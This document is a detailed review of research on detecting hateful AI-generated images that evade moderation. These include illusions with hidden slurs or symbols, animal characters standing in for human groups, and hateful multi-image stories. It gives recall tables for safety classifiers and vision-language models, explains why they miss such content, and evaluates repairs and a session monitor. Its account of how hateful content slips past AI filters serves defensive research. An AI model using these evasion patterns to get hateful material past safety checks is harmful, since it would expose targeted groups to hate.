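Sending doubtful images to a larger model helps only if that model can recognize what the smaller one missed, and both usually fail on one kind of AI-generated picture. Up close, the picture shows an ordinary scene, such as a street or a forest, but from across a room or in a thumbnail, the same shapes and shadows form a word or a symbol. In a well-known harmless example, the clothes of people walking down a city street at night spell "OBEY". Researchers call the picture a hateful illusion when the hidden message is a slur, a hateful slogan or a hate symbol.

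### First reports of extremist use

The first known report of extremists hiding hateful content in AI-generated images dates from 13 November 2023. In *For the Lulz?*, an article for the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, Cauberghs (2023) described a change on 4chan "over the last few weeks" from openly antisemitic AI memes to pictures that hid the same content. The hidden content included an antisemitic caricature, Nazi symbols and racist slogans.

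ADL's *Propaganda for Fun* (May 2024) reports that 4chan users began threads promoting AI-made propaganda around September 2023, and that similar pictures later appeared on Telegram, Gab, X and TikTok. In April 2024 a white supremacist group rented three billboards near Detroit, one of which appears to show Hitler's face in an AI-generated mountain range. The billboard company said the messages were "discreet enough to make it past the company's filters". The sources used here don't count the pictures, so they don't show how common the practice is.

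### Recall on plain and hidden messages

*Hate in Plain Sight*, a paper presented at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2025, is the main test of moderation software on such pictures. Its researchers started with 1,860 generated scenes, each meant to hide one of 62 messages (23 slurs or phrases and 39 pictures of symbols). Three annotators looked at every scene, and then at blurred and shrunken copies if they had noticed nothing. They found a complete message in 1,571 scenes, which make up the Hateful Illusion dataset. In 540 of these, about a third, they saw the message only in the altered copies, even though they knew what to look for. A reviewer who sees a post once, at normal size, would probably miss many of these messages.

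The researchers tested six classifiers and nine vision-language models on the dataset and on 62 images that show the messages plainly. Every image in both sets is hateful, so the reported "accuracy" is recall. The table gives recall for all six classifiers and three of the vision-language models.

| System | Plain words (23) | Plain symbols (39) | Hidden words (604) | Hidden symbols (967) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
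| OpenAI's moderation service | 4.3% | 2.6% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Google SafeSearch | 0% | 15.4% | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| Microsoft's image service | 0% | 12.8% | 0% | 0.9% |
| Microsoft's multimodal service | 21.7% | 43.6% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Stable Diffusion's built-in filter | 65.2% | 23.1% | 3.3% | 3.6% |
| Q16 | 69.6% | 84.6% | 20.9% | 24.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 2.3% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 2 | 87.0% | 89.7% | 3.0% | 4.3% |
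| LLaVA-Next | 8.7% | 43.6% | 0.5% | 0.7% |

The results for the vision-language models are averages over three yes-or-no questions, two of which included an instruction to look for hidden patterns. With a longer instruction to work through the picture step by step, LLaVA-Next found 10.2% of the hidden words and 9.0% of the hidden symbols, the best result of the nine, while GPT-4o fell to 0.4% on both.

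The plain images help separate evasions from coverage gaps. OpenAI's service flagged only one plain word and one plain symbol, because it has no hate category for images. SafeSearch has none either, so hiding the message made little difference to these two services. Microsoft's image service has a hate category but still missed 34 of the 39 plain symbols, so hiding can account for only a small part of its misses. Microsoft's multimodal service flagged 17 of the 39 plain symbols and about 2 of the 967 hidden ones, so some of its misses are evasions. Most of Q16's misses and all of GPT-4o's are evasions.

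GPT-4o scored perfectly on the plain messages because the researchers began with 70 candidates and dropped the eight that GPT-4o didn't judge hateful. That makes the plain images a poor basis for ranking GPT-4o against other models, but it also means GPT-4o could recognize every message when it wasn't hidden.

Q16 flagged the most hateful illusions, 23%, but it also flagged 17% of harmless pictures that hide a digit. It learned to recognize morally negative pictures in general, so it may often be responding to the visible scene, such as a ruined building, rather than the hidden message. LLaVA-Next flagged 9% of the digit pictures, close to its best recall on hateful ones. GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model, flagged 10% of the digit pictures and about 1% of the hateful ones. The other systems flagged few pictures of either kind.

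### CamHarmTI and tests of newer models

*When Harmful Content Gets Camouflaged* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, December 2025) introduced CamHarmTI, a benchmark of more than 4,500 posts in which the picture supplies a word missing from a sentence. The completed sentence is hate speech, a threat or encouragement of self-harm. In some posts, ordinary objects such as seashells spell out the word. In others, the word is visible only in the scene as a whole, or appears as slight differences in brightness.

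The researchers tested twelve models. GPT-4o read 90.6% of the words when seashells or similar objects spelled them, but 0.3% when the whole scene formed them. No model read more than 2.1% of the words formed by the whole scene. (The paper's summary gives 2.10% as GPT-4o's score, but the detailed results list that figure for LLaVA-1.5-7B.) Four people who knew that the pictures contained hidden words read 95.75% of them. In a separate test, 114 people who hadn't been told about hidden words judged six posts each, and correctly called roughly two thirds to three quarters of them harmful.

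Some models flagged many of the posts without reading the hidden word. LLaVA-1.5-13B called 38.9% of the whole-scene posts harmful but read only 0.4% of the hidden words. The researchers had kept only posts that the model judged harmless without the hidden word, so few of these flags can reflect an understanding of the message. A test that counts only flags would have scored them as correct.

More recent models haven't clearly improved. *SMSP* (Tu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on digits, letters and Chinese characters hidden in generated scenes. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 read 3.3% of them, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 read 3.5% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro read 5.2%, while ten people averaged 99%. The newest results are in *GestaltBench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, November 2026), which tested eleven models on several kinds of visual puzzle. Three of these kinds hide something in a generated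 scene, and the table shows how often the models and seven human participants named what was hidden.

| Hidden content | GPT-4o (2024) | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Best of the 11 models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 4.6% | 2.0% | 8.4% | 8.4% | 82.9% |
| Phrase | 7.9% | 0.9% | 14.0% | 17.5% | 88.6% |
| Animal | 1.6% | 1.4% | 3.0% | 5.0% | 80.0% |

GPT-5.5 did worse than GPT-4o on all three. The test's instructions may partly explain this, because they asked each model to describe the picture and hinted only at the type of thing to look for. A model got no credit for describing the visible scene well. But the wording can't explain the whole gap. When Pu and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 and two other models the same questions as the people, the models solved 18–30% of a sample of all the puzzles and the people solved 67%.

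The models also had only one attempt and no tools. They might do much better if they could shrink or blur the picture before answering, because both steps have helped in other tests. Neither study covers the strongest models available in December 2026.

### Why models miss the larger pattern

*Hate in Plain Sight* attributes the classifiers' failures to image encoders that represent the surface scene and lose the pattern formed by the whole. Q16, Stable Diffusion's filter, and the open models LLaVA and CogVLM all use CLIP's image encoder. When the researchers plotted CLIP's embeddings of the hateful illusions, pictures of the same scene clustered together whatever message they hid. The embeddings were also closer to the text describing the scene than to the text of the hidden message.

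The researchers then mapped which parts of a picture CLIP associates with a given phrase. In an image of a damaged building with a misogynistic symbol hidden in it, the map highlighted the right places for "truck" and "red bricks", which are visible in the scene, but the wrong places for the symbol.

When the nine vision-language models were asked what they could see in 260 of the digit pictures, the best of them, Gemini 2, named the digit 9.5% of the time. A digit breaks no policy, so neither safety refusals nor ignorance of hate symbols can explain this failure.

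The researchers suggest several causes. Most captions in CLIP's training data describe the most obvious thing in a picture, and the data contain few illusions of this kind. CLIP also processes each picture in one fixed way, whereas a person can squint or step back.

The clusters show that the scene dominates the embedding, but some trace of the message must remain in it. In *Now You See the Hate*, a small network trained on CLIP's embeddings of the unaltered pictures separated hateful illusions from digit pictures with a balanced accuracy of 79.5%, where guessing gives 50%.

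Tu and colleagues tested the cause more directly by changing the pictures. Brightness changes over short distances in fine texture, but mostly over longer distances in the hidden characters. Nearly all of CLIP's strongest attention fell on the characters in clean images of them, compared with 59.6% in the illusions. Removing the fine texture from the illusions raised the share to 73.7%, which is good evidence that texture draws attention away from the message.

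Li and colleagues traced the weakness to the early layers of the image encoder. They retrained the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, on CamHarmTI examples and left its language model unchanged. The retrained model read 89.3% of the words formed by a whole scene, up from 0.5%, and retraining only the early layers did nearly as well. A larger language model didn't help, and the 72-billion-parameter version read only 0.6% without retraining. The test contained only harmful posts, so it didn't measure whether the retrained model also flags more harmless ones.

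### Repairs and their cost in false alarms

If fine texture hides the message from the model, removing the texture should help. Of the image transformations tested on the Hateful Illusion dataset, the most effective was to blur the picture and then raise its contrast with histogram equalization, which spreads the brightness values over the full range. GPT-4o's recall rose from 3% to 70% and Q16's from 21% to 82%. Even then, none of the four commercial services found more than 7% of the messages. OpenAI's service and SafeSearch have no hate category for images, and Microsoft's two services had missed most of the messages even when they weren't hidden.

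Q16's 82% recall on the blurred scenes is suspiciously high. It flagged only 49 of the 62 messages (79%) when they were shown plainly, so it is unlikely to have recognized a larger share of them after blurring. It probably flagged some of the processed pictures because of how the processing made them look. The researchers measured false positives only on unprocessed pictures, so their results don't show whether the higher recall came with more false positives.

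*Now You See the Hate* reports that fixed filters such as blurring reached a balanced accuracy of at most about 60% on a mixture of hateful illusions and harmless digit pictures. At that balanced accuracy, a filter that caught 80% of the hateful illusions would also flag 60% of the harmless pictures. The comparison didn't include GPT-4o, and neither paper reports how often GPT-4o flags harmless pictures after blurring.

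Blurring also makes ordinary pictures harder to interpret. When Tu and colleagues replaced each picture with a blurred, high-contrast copy, accuracy on questions about everyday photographs fell from 70.0% to 45.5%. Their own method keeps the original and adds three smaller copies with the fine detail filtered out. With this method, accuracy on the everyday photographs was 71.0%, and recognition of harmful hidden patterns rose from 4.3% to 71.0%. Processing time rose by about a third. A platform using this kind of method would need to check altered copies as well as the original, and each copy could produce false alarms.

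Whether shrinking a picture helps a model recognize its hidden content depends on the model. Li, Cai and Wang (2025) found in *SemVink* that leading models recognized at most 5.36% of the hidden content in 112 pictures, but over 99% once the pictures were only 32 to 128 pixels across. In a later test on the same pictures, shrinking them reduced a much smaller model's recognition from 17.0% to 2.7%.

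Training a classifier on illusions works better than using a fixed filter. *Hate in Plain Sight* used about 3,000 illusions, half of them hateful, and kept a fifth for testing. A classifier of Q16's design was 63.7% accurate with CLIP unchanged and 93.8% accurate when training also adjusted CLIP. The second version's precision of 0.931 and recall of 0.947 imply that it flagged about 7% of the harmless illusions.

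That test contained only illusions, so it doesn't show how the classifier performs on ordinary photographs. The researchers also appear to have split the dataset by image rather than by message. If so, nearly every hateful message in the test had also appeared in training, and the classifier may have learned to recognize those 62 messages rather than hidden hateful messages in general. The researchers warn that the dataset may be too small for training.

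The method in *Now You See the Hate* compares each picture with a library of known words and symbols. It makes seven versions of the picture, including blurred, high-contrast and outline versions, and compares each with the same version of every library image. A trained component sets the weight of each version. The method found 95.9% of the hateful messages and wrongly flagged 9.4% of the digit pictures. Most of the messages it missed were faint symbols. It did worse on families of symbols absent from its training, so adding a new symbol to the library may not be enough to detect it reliably.

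These false positive rates apply to harmless illusions, which are probably a tiny share of uploads. The rate on ordinary pictures would matter more to a platform, but none of these studies measured it. As with hate symbols, even a rate of 0.1% would probably produce far more false alarms than correct detections. Reviewers would need to see the altered copy as well as the original, or they might clear pictures that the check had correctly flagged.

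## Hateful meaning in animal characters and image sequences

Detectors miss hidden messages when they fail to make out part of the picture, but they also miss two kinds of hateful image in which every object is plainly visible. One kind uses animals to represent a human group, and the other tells a hateful story across several pictures that each look harmless. No single visible feature conveys the meaning, so a detector has to work out whom the animals represent or what one picture implies about the next.

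### Precedents in Nazi propaganda

Nazi propaganda used both animal characters and image sequences. A notorious sequence in the 1940 film *Der ewige Jude* ("The Eternal Jew") compares Jews to rats that carry disease and devour resources, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Der ewige Jude*. The publisher of the newspaper *Der Stürmer* also produced illustrated children's books. *The Poisonous Mushroom* (1938), a series of short stories built on antisemitic stereotypes, went through four editions and 40,000 copies, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Pages from the Antisemitic Children's Book The Poisonous Mushroom*. An earlier book from the same publisher, Bauer's *Trust No Fox on His Green Heath* (1936), had a print run of about 100,000, and many schools used it.

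*Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) uses two pictures from the 1936 book to show how a sequence can be hateful when its parts are not. In the first, a prosperous couple consults a thin Jewish lawyer. In the second, the couple is poor and the lawyer is fat and rich. Together the pictures imply that the lawyer stole from the couple, though neither shows a theft.

In December 2021 a Croatian Facebook page posted an edited Pied Piper cartoon in which the rats stood for ethnic Serbs. The video never mentioned Serbs, but viewers recognized them from a town's name, a song and a tractor, which alluded to a 1995 military operation that reportedly displaced and killed Serb civilians. Users reported the video 397 times, but Croatian-speaking reviewers decided about 40 times that it broke no rules. The Oversight Board concluded in *Knin cartoon* (2022) that the reviewers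 had thought the rule required an explicit comparison between Serbs and rats. Meta removed the video only after the Board took up the case. A classifier trained on the reviewers' decisions would have learned that the video was acceptable.

### Recall on images with animal characters

AnthroHate, the dataset that Chu and colleagues published in November 2026, contains 4,370 AI-generated images based on 65 scenes that are hateful when people appear in them. The images replace the people with cats, rabbits, foxes, pigs or Labubu, a toy monster with a humanlike body, and keep the rest of the scene much the same. Annotators judged every image hateful.

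Thirty of the 65 scenes were pictures of people from Wikimedia Commons. The table gives recall on those originals, on edited versions with animal characters, and on the whole dataset.

| Detector | 30 originals with people | Edited versions with animal characters | All 4,370 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 76.6% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 97% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
| Q16 | 80% | 65.8% | 57.0% |
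| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83% | 48.3% | 42.5% |
| LlavaGuard | 70% | 37.5% | 28.0% |

Comparing the first two columns is fairer than comparing the first with the last, because the edited versions come from the same 30 pictures. Every detector lost at least 14 points of recall on the edited versions. All five had flagged most of the originals, so many of the misses are evasions rather than hateful content the detectors already failed to catch. The size of the loss is less certain, because each original picture accounts for more than three points of recall and the image generators may have changed more than the characters.

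The labels add some doubt too. Before judging an image, annotators saw the original picture or a description of the scene with people in it. Their agreement was 96%, but because nearly all the images were hateful, this amounts to a Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, of only 0.562. Most disagreements concerned ambiguous cues, such as whether an animal's clothing had a hateful purpose. Without the original, a person might not find some of these images hateful either, but the study didn't test this.

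Of the images, 10.4% got past all five detectors, and only 18.4% were flagged by all five. Recall also varied by character, by 26 points for Q16 and 9 points for GPT-5.5.

### Evidence that detectors rely on human features

Four of the five detectors had their highest recall on Labubu, the most humanlike of the characters. Chu and colleagues suggest that its human likeness makes the stereotypes easier to recognize.

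They also examined which parts of an image affected a detector's score. For LlavaGuard, they divided each picture into 64 squares, covered one square at a time with gray, and measured how the probability of the answer "hateful" changed. In pictures of people, covering a stereotyped face or body lowered the probability. Covering the same features in the animal versions usually made little difference or raised it. For one scene, the probability was 0.881 with a person and 0.377 with a cat. Similar maps for Q16 showed a weaker response to the face when an animal replaced the person.

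These maps are weak evidence about the cause, partly because Chu and colleagues mapped Q16 only on pairs where it had missed the animal version. A map of what supports a low score will probably show little support anywhere, whatever lowered the score. The researchers say that the selected pairs don't establish a single cause for all the errors.

A further test looked at CLIP, the embedding model on which Q16 and many other models depend. In one hateful picture of a cat, CLIP responded to phrases describing the stereotype in the right parts of the image, so it had not lost the hateful cue. Some of those parts overlapped with the ones where it responded to "cat" and "cute animal", which might confuse a classifier that uses CLIP's output.

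The repairs provide better evidence, because one of them changed the characters' form while keeping the rest of the scene.

### Restating the scene with people

The repair, called depiction reversal, needs no training and takes three steps:

1. A vision-language model describes the layout, actions, clothing, props, background and any words in the picture, with little attention to the species of the characters.
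2. A language model rewrites the description with human figures in place of the animals and keeps the rest of the scene.
3. A language model decides whether the rewritten scene is hateful and explains why.

Chu and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Flash for all three steps. They tested the method on 3,495 hateful and 3,650 harmless images and compared it with simpler and more expensive repairs. The false alarms in the table are approximate because they are calculated from recall and F1, except for the 3 in the depiction reversal row, which the researchers report.

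| Method | Recall | F1 | False alarms among 3,650 harmless images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, definition of hate only | 0.761 | 0.864 | fewer than 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash, definition of hate only | 0.669 | 0.801 | fewer than 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash, longer instructions | 0.814 | 0.897 | fewer than 10 |
| Description, then judgment | 0.692 | 0.795 | about 170 |
| Depiction reversal | 0.927 | 0.962 | 3 |
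| Qwen3.5-4B, first training stage | 0.853 | 0.904 | about 120 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, both training stages | 0.972 | 0.979 | about 50 |

The longer instructions described the forms that hate can take and told the model to consider whether the scene would be hateful with people in place of the animals. They helped LlavaGuard most, raising its recall from 0.288 to 0.644, but raised GPT-5.5's recall by only three points. Gemini did better still when it replaced the animals with people as a separate step.

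Leaving out the second step of depiction reversal lowered recall from 0.927 to 0.692. Both versions used the same describing and judging models, so this is good evidence that the judging model recognizes the stereotype more easily when the scene contains people. It doesn't show that Q16 or LlavaGuard fails for the same reason. Restating the scene also removed nearly all the false alarms, perhaps because the judging model has less to misinterpret in a description of an everyday scene with people.

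Depiction reversal missed 255 hateful images. In some cases the description left out a small prop or words in the background, and in others the rewriting lost the hateful meaning. The judge doesn't receive the picture, so it can't correct either mistake.

The other strong repair is to train Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, to do the three steps in a single response. The model first learned from worked examples that Gemini had written using the annotators' labels and explanations. The second stage used reinforcement learning, with 70% of the reward for the correct label and 10% each for following the format, covering a checklist and naming the targeted group. This stage raised recall from 0.853 to 0.972.

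The trained model has the highest F1, but it wrongly flagged about 1.3% of harmless images (around 50), compared with 0.08% for depiction reversal. At those rates, a million harmless images would produce roughly 13,000 false alarms with the trained model and about 800 with depiction reversal. Depiction reversal might be the better choice on a platform, where hateful images are much rarer than in this test, in which they made up nearly half the images. However, it needs three model calls per image, which would be expensive to run on every upload.

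### How well the animal repairs generalize

Chu and colleagues separated training from testing more carefully than many earlier studies did. They trained on images from 13 scenes and tested on images from the other 52, so no test image was a variant of a training image. They also left Labubu out of training, and the model still found 96.6% of the hateful Labubu images, which means it had learned more than a list of scenes and characters.

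But one team chose all the scenes from the same two sources, and the same generators drew the hateful images on both sides of the train-test split. The 3,495 hateful test images are variants of 52 scenes, about 67 for each, so they are weaker evidence of performance on new scenes than their number suggests. The strict screening of the 4chan pictures also favored clear cases, and a more ambiguous caricature would probably be harder to detect.

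The harmless images are an easier test than the hateful ones. Most come from 100 everyday, positive or neutral scenes that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote, and another 450 came from a web search. Unlike the benign confounders in Hateful Memes, they aren't matched to hateful counterparts, so a detector could do well by flagging any picture of animals that shows hostility or a historical stereotype. Three false alarms in 3,650 are therefore weak evidence of how a detector would handle an anti-racist cartoon, a museum's scan of old propaganda, or a fable in which one animal mistreats another.

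Depiction reversal also assumes that a scene would still be hateful with people in it, and Chu and colleagues chose scenes for which this was true. When a picture compares Jews to rats, the animal itself is the insult, so rewriting the picture with people could remove what makes it hateful. AnthroHate contains no rats or apes, so it doesn't test depiction reversal on these older forms of dehumanization. A service could judge both the original and the rewritten descriptions, but the version of the method without rewriting raised far more false alarms.

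In *A multimodal critical perspective on the challenges of automatic detection*, Polli (2025) manually analyzed racist memes that portray people as apes and concluded that interpreting them takes cultural knowledge and an understanding of how picture and words interact. Interpreting the Pied Piper cartoon likewise required knowledge of Croatian history. AnthroHate's stereotypes come mainly from English-language online communities, and Chu and colleagues acknowledge its narrow range of cultures as a limitation.

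### Recall on stories told over several pictures

Leng and colleagues released HatefulVisualStory in August 2026 to test whether detectors can connect several pictures. The team, which includes some of the people behind AnthroHate, collected 4,151 posts from 4chan's politics board. Two annotators selected posts whose meaning depended on the relationship between at least two parts, then kept those that attacked or harmed a group. After the researchers excluded stories that sexualized children, 55 remained.

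The dataset shows each story as two to five AI-generated pictures. Combining the stories with three image generators, two languages and three drawing styles gave 990 possible sets, and annotators found a hateful version for 969 of them. For each story the researchers also wrote a harmless one with similar people and settings, which gave 990 harmless sets. These controls are more demanding than AnthroHate's everyday scenes because the subject of the pictures doesn't reveal the label.

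Five of the 55 stories are dark versions of children's tales. The researchers counted them as attacks on children as a vulnerable group, but a detector using a definition of hate based on race, religion or similar traits could reasonably call them harmless. These five stories are too few to explain most of the misses below.

Some detectors accept only one image, so the researchers joined each set into a single tall image for them. Others received the images separately, in order. In the table, FPR is the false positive rate.

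| Detector | Joined: recall | Joined: FPR | Separate: recall | Separate: FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 66.7% | 3.1% | 67.5% | 0.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 51.5% | 1.1% | 48.9% | 0.6% |
| Q16 | 34.9% | 8.1% | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | not tested | not tested | 25.9% | 0.4% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 7.3% | 1.0% | not tested | not tested |
| Llama Guard 4 | not tested | not tested | 1.4% | 0.0% |
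| LlavaGuard | 0.0% | 0.0% | not tested | not tested |

The dedicated safety models found at most 34.9% of the hateful sets, while a general vision-language model found 67.5%. The safety models scored low partly because of gaps in what they cover. OpenAI's service has no hate category for images, Llama Guard 4 judges conversations with a chatbot, and LlavaGuard is designed to judge single images.

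That explanation doesn't apply to Gemini and Claude Haiku, since the researchers asked them directly whether the set was hateful. Sending the pictures separately hardly changed their recall, though it cut Gemini's false positive rate from 3.1% to 0.2%. The main difficulty was therefore probably connecting the pictures rather than making out their details.

### Judging the whole set

To help the model make the connection, Leng and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite describe the complete story before judging it. On joined pictures, this raised recall from 66.7% to 80.2% and lowered the false positive rate from 3.1% to 0.3%. On separate pictures, recall rose from 67.5% to 76.6%, with no false positives. To write the description, the model has to state what changed from one picture to the next, and it can then judge that statement directly.

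The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 200 hateful and 200 harmless sets to write its reasons and then a label. Its recall rose from 25.9% to 78.9%, but its false positive rate also rose, from 0.4% to 5.9%. The describing method had almost the same recall without training or false alarms, so it would suit most platforms better.

The training and test sets contained different pictures but shared some stories, so the researchers scored the trained model separately on the 25 stories it hadn't seen in training. Recall was 76.7% and the false positive rate was 7.1%, only slightly worse than on the whole test set, so memorizing particular stories explains little of the improvement. However, the unseen stories came from the same board and the same two weeks as the others, and the same people adapted them, wrote their harmless counterparts and used the same generators to draw them. The drop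 of about two points therefore measures only the effect of new stories within one collection, and performance could drop much more on a new collection.

Two related studies suggest how to test this, although neither uses HatefulVisualStory. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026) trains a guard model to analyze several images together before labeling them. It includes harmless sets as controls to check whether the model wrongly finds unsafe stories in unrelated pictures. It also tests the model on images from UnsafeBench and LlavaGuard's dataset, which were not used in training. Both contain only single images, so they can show whether the training helped or harmed ordinary moderation, but not whether the model can interpret stories from a new source.

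*Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) studies harmless pictures that become harmful when paired with harmless captions. Vision-language models usually understood the picture and the words separately but failed to connect them, much as they do with several pictures. Training the models on reasoning as well as labels improved results in 81% of the tests on other datasets, by an average of 2.5 points of macro-F1. Leng and colleagues report much larger gains on their own data, of 9 to 53 points in recall. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but the contrast is a reason to expect smaller gains on other data.

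### Monitoring an image-generation session

A company that runs an image generator can intervene before the story is complete, because it receives every request. But individual checks stopped few of the hateful stories. Across the five generators Leng and colleagues tested, at least one picture failed to appear in only 2.2% to 6.2% of sessions, and some of those failures may have been unrelated to safety.

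OpenAI's safety document *ChatGPT Images 2.0* lists checks on the request, on any image the user supplies and on the finished picture. *ChatGPT Images 2.5* adds an analysis of supplied images together with the prompt, to detect malicious edits. This takes some context into account, but a story can also depend on requests the user made several turns earlier.

The monitor that Leng and colleagues propose checks the whole session:

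1. When the user makes a new request, the monitor adds it to all the earlier requests, in order.
2. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, acting as a separate judge, decides whether the accumulated requests have a hateful meaning.
3. If they do, the system blocks the new request and ends the session. Otherwise the image generator draws the next picture.

The researchers used a separate judge because image generators often respond to a safety question by drawing a picture. When they asked one generator to judge 100 sets, only 68% of its responses were correct, counting any response without a valid label as an error.

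The monitor caught 107 of 110 hateful sequences, a recall of 97.3%, and wrongly stopped 2 of 110 harmless ones, a false positive rate of 1.8%. With so few harmless sequences, the true false positive rate could plausibly be from about 0.2% to 6%. An image service would need a much larger sample of ordinary sessions to estimate how many comics and picture books the monitor would interrupt.

In a second test, the user supplied the first picture and typed the remaining requests. The monitor judged that picture together with all the requests so far. It caught 92.6% of the 969 hateful stories and stopped none of the 990 harmless ones. Some of the story's context was only in the picture, which may have lowered recall.

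The monitor had an easier task than a detector that receives only the finished images. The requests described each picture, including any dialogue, so the judge could compare sentences instead of interpreting drawings. Leng and colleagues wrote both the hateful and the harmless sequences, and real users may phrase their requests less clearly. They tested only sessions of two to five pictures, and none in which the user tries several versions of a story.

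A social network that receives the finished pictures has no session to monitor. It would have to judge the whole set, for which the best recall was 80.2%. The test supplied complete sets in the right order, but a social network would first have to work out which pictures belong together. This is harder when a story is spread over several posts or accounts, because only pictures in a single post come grouped.

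## Thresholds, human review and enforcement on platforms

A social network scores every upload, and nearly all uploads are harmless. Suppose 1,000 of a million images are hateful, and a detector has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 900 hateful images and 9,990 harmless ones. If the platform removed everything the detector flagged, only about 8% of the removed images would be hateful.

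### How rarity lowers precision

Precision depends on the recall r, the false positive rate f and the share h of all images that are hateful:

precision = (r × h) / (r × h + f × (1 − h))

The table applies this to a million images, with a recall of 90% throughout.

| Share of images that are hateful | False positive rate | Hateful images flagged | Harmless images flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
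| 0.1% | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| 1% | 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |

A tenfold increase in the share of images that are hateful raises precision about as much as a tenfold cut in the false positive rate. With its published recall of 57% and false positive rate of 0.2% on hate, SafeVision would have a precision of about 22% if one image in a thousand were hateful.

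One in a thousand is a realistic order of magnitude for prevalence, the share of views that go to content that breaks a platform's rules. For the second quarter of 2026, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives an estimated prevalence on Facebook of 0.07–0.08% for nudity and sexual activity and 0.20–0.21% for violent and graphic content.

### Removal, review or reduced distribution

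A platform that knows the probability p that an image is hateful can compare the expected loss from each possible action. In a hypothetical example, one human review counts as a loss of 1 unit, leaving a hateful image up as 10, and wrongly removing a harmless one as 40. The example also assumes that showing an image to fewer people prevents 80% of the harm if the image is hateful, and does 30% as much harm as removal if it is harmless.

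| Action | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Leave the image up | 10p |
| Reduce its distribution | 2p + 12(1 − p) |
| Remove it automatically | 40(1 − p) |
| Send it to a reviewer who is always right | 1 |

Without reviewers, a platform minimizes its expected loss by leaving an image up when p, the probability that it is hateful, is below 0.60, reducing its distribution when p is from 0.60 to 0.93, and removing it when p is above 0.93. With reviewers, the platform should send them every image with p between 0.10 and 0.975.

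Few platforms have the staff for that. At one minute per image, the 10,890 images flagged in the first example would take 181 hours to review. At the same flagging rate, a billion uploads would take about 22,700 eight-hour shifts. Reviewing one image leaves less time for the others, so the cost of a review rises as the queue grows. At a cost of 4 units, review is the best choice only from 0.40 to 0.80, and above 6 units it never is. A larger model can take over part of the queue, as in the cascades described earlier. MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026) reported in June that Meta planned to send more of its human review requests to language models by the end of the year.

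The harm values are judgments, and changing them moves the thresholds. If wrongly removing a harmless image did 90 units of harm instead of 40, the platform would need more confidence before removing anything. Thresholds also have to refer to real probabilities, so the platform has to have people label a sample of images at each score to measure what share are hateful. For images that the classifier scores at 0.95, that share may not be 95%.

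### What platforms disclose

For hateful conduct, Meta publishes the amount of content it acted on, the share it found before anyone reported it, the amount users appealed, the amount it restored, and prevalence. It doesn't separate images from text or video in any of these measures. The amount restored is a poor measure of error because many people never appeal and Meta restores some posts when circumstances change.

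In late 2025, Meta began to publish its overall precision, the share of its removals that were correct. *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives figures of more than 90% for Facebook and more than 87% for Instagram. By the end of June 2026, they were about 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram. Meta also reports that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content posted, but that figure is less informative because a company that removed nothing would have a rate of 0%.

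The precision figures combine all of Meta's policies, so they give almost no information about precision on hateful content. *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, by Nightingale, reports more than 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook in the third quarter of 2025. At a precision of 90%, that implies about 365 million removals. Facebook acted on only 1.2 million items of hateful conduct that quarter, about 0.3% of the total. Even if all those decisions had been wrong, overall precision would have fallen by only about 0.3 points.

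The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, as well as the number of complaints and how often they reversed a decision. The largest platforms must report twice a year and give accuracy for each official EU language. But the Act defines neither accuracy nor error rate, so a company could count as errors only the removals that users successfully appealed. It also doesn't require separate error rates for images. Platforms do send a record of each restriction to the European Commission's public database, including the type of content and whether software made the decision. Researchers can therefore count the images a platform removed as illegal or harmful speech, but they can't tell how many of those removals were wrong or how many hateful images stayed up.

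Appeals may also become less independent of the first decision. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta's software was deleting accounts by mistake and that users could often appeal only through more AI.

### Meta's case for fewer automated removals

Until January 2025, Meta's software looked for all kinds of hateful conduct and removed what it found. Since then, the software has still detected possible violations, but Meta has generally removed them only after a user reports them or a trusted partner (an outside organization that can bring posts to Meta's attention) escalates them. Exceptions include countries in crisis. Meta kept automatic enforcement for the most severe violations, such as terrorism and child sexual exploitation. Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg also announced that the filters would "require much higher confidence before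 taking down content", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation*.

Meta argued that it was making too many mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that in December 2024, when the company was removing millions of items a day, one or two of every ten removals may have been wrong. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, agreed that automated flagging had caused many mistakes and pointed to reports that Meta had heavily censored LGBTQ+ content (EFF, 2025). Benjamin Good, a Meta policy director, told an Australian royal commission on antisemitism in July 2026 that Jewish users had complained of losing posts that spoke out against antisemitism.

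Relying on user reports raises precision, because hateful images are more common among reported posts than among all uploads. If 5% of reported images were hateful, the detector from the first example, with the same recall and false positive rate, would have a precision of 83% instead of 8%. But it can act only on what users report. If they report 30% of the hateful images, overall recall falls from 90% to 27%.

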